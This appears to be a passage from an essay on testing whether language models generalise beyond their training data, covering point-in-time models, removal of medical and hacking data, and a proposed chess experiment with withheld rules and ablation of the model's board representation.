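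A more ambitious test is whether a model could make a discovery that came after its training text ends. The training text for *GPT-1905*, which has 3.29 billion parameters, ends just before Einstein published special relativity. If the model produced the theory, the result would still need careful interpretation, because much of the theory was close to work already in print. Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations for how moving clocks and rulers change, and Henri Poincaré had written about a principle of relativity.

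A series of models with different training cutoffs would make comparisons easier. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* presents models of up to 4 billion parameters, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. Any event in that period therefore falls after the cutoffs of some versions and before those of others. The difference in how well the two groups answer questions about the event approximates counterfactual memorisation for everything written about it, though later versions also differ in other ways.

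### Models with a subject removed

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a collection of educational web pages while trying to keep biology. A classifier marked medical tokens, and the model could neither read nor learn from them. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. On medicine, the largest model did no better than one trained on unfiltered text with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead of tokens was far less effective, lowering performance on medicine only to that of a model trained on unfiltered text with about a thirtieth of the computing power.

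The model did not work out medicine from biology, but hardly anyone could, because the choice and dose of a drug for an infection depend on trials and conventions that a biology textbook doesn't contain. Similarly, a model trained on text up to 1930 can't be expected to work out the events of 1950. A test of generalisation has to leave out material that follows from what remains, or from what remains together with the prompt. The experiment is better evidence about refusal. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions, and generalised from that refusal training better than an unfiltered model did. Apparently, a model can learn to recognise questions it should refuse on a subject without having been trained on the subject itself.

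Commercial filtering is usually too untidy to show whether a model has generalised. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Any hacking skill the model still has could look like generalisation from ordinary programming. But Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. If K3's pretraining data included material about cyberattacks, the later filtering could not have undone that exposure.

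*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides better material for experiments because its data and 6.9-billion-parameter models are public, and the models come in filtered and unfiltered versions. The baseline was trained on 550 billion tokens. Other researchers can compare models trained with and without the removed text, and search the filtered data for material the filter missed.

### A combined experiment

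None of these methods is enough alone, but one experiment could combine them. It would need a world whose correct answers a program can compute, described in text that researchers control completely. For example, the researchers could train a language model on ordinary prose plus chess games. They would train several copies of the model on the full data and, for each of the three gaps in the table below, several more on data with that gap.

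The hardest gap concerns *en passant*, a rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. The researchers would delete every explanation of the rule and cut off each game before the first position where the rule could apply. The test prompt would then explain the rule.

| Withheld from training | What is new in the test | Prediction for a world model | Prediction for a nearest-example program |
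|---|---|---|---|
| One order of moves into a common opening | The string | Same accuracy as for other orders | Depends on how similar the closest game looks |
| Positions with two queens of one colour | The state | Legal play, including when the second queen gives check | Legal simple moves, mistakes over checks and pins |
| *En passant* | The rule | Allows the capture, but only on the very next move | Allows only ordinary pawn captures |

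Researchers should build the nearest-example program and record its score before testing the model. For each test position, the program would find the most similar training example and copy its answer. The researchers should try several measures of similarity, based on the text and on the board, so that nobody can later object that they left out the right one. The positions the program gets wrong are the informative ones. Suppose the program is right on 800 of 1,000 positions and the model is right on 950. If the model's correct answers include all of those 800, it is right on 150 of the other 200, so its accuracy where copying fails is 75%. Generalisation should be judged by this figure rather than by the overall accuracy of 95%.

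The leak filters also need testing, which the researchers could do by planting 200 reworded explanations of *en passant* in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the filters remove. If they remove 190, about 5% of the genuine explanations probably remain, provided the planted ones are no easier to spot.

The last step is the damage test described earlier, applied to the model's record of the board. The researchers should locate the record using familiar games only, so that they don't tune the edit to the result they hope for. Suppose the experiment gave these figures:

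| Positions | Undamaged | Board record disabled | Other activations damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Withheld states | 94% | 34% | 89% |

Disabling the board record lowers the score by 10 points on familiar positions and 60 on withheld ones, a difference of 50. The control damage lowers it by 3 and 5 points, a difference of 2. So about 48 points of the extra loss on withheld positions would be specific to the board record. The model would be using heuristics in familiar games and its world model in unfamiliar ones.

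If accuracy collapsed on both kinds of position, the model would be using its board record everywhere, including on the withheld states. If accuracy stayed high on both, either the model would have found its answers in some other way or the edit would have missed part of the record. To distinguish these two explanations, the researchers could edit the record to show a different board, as in the Othello experiments, and see whether the moves changed to match.
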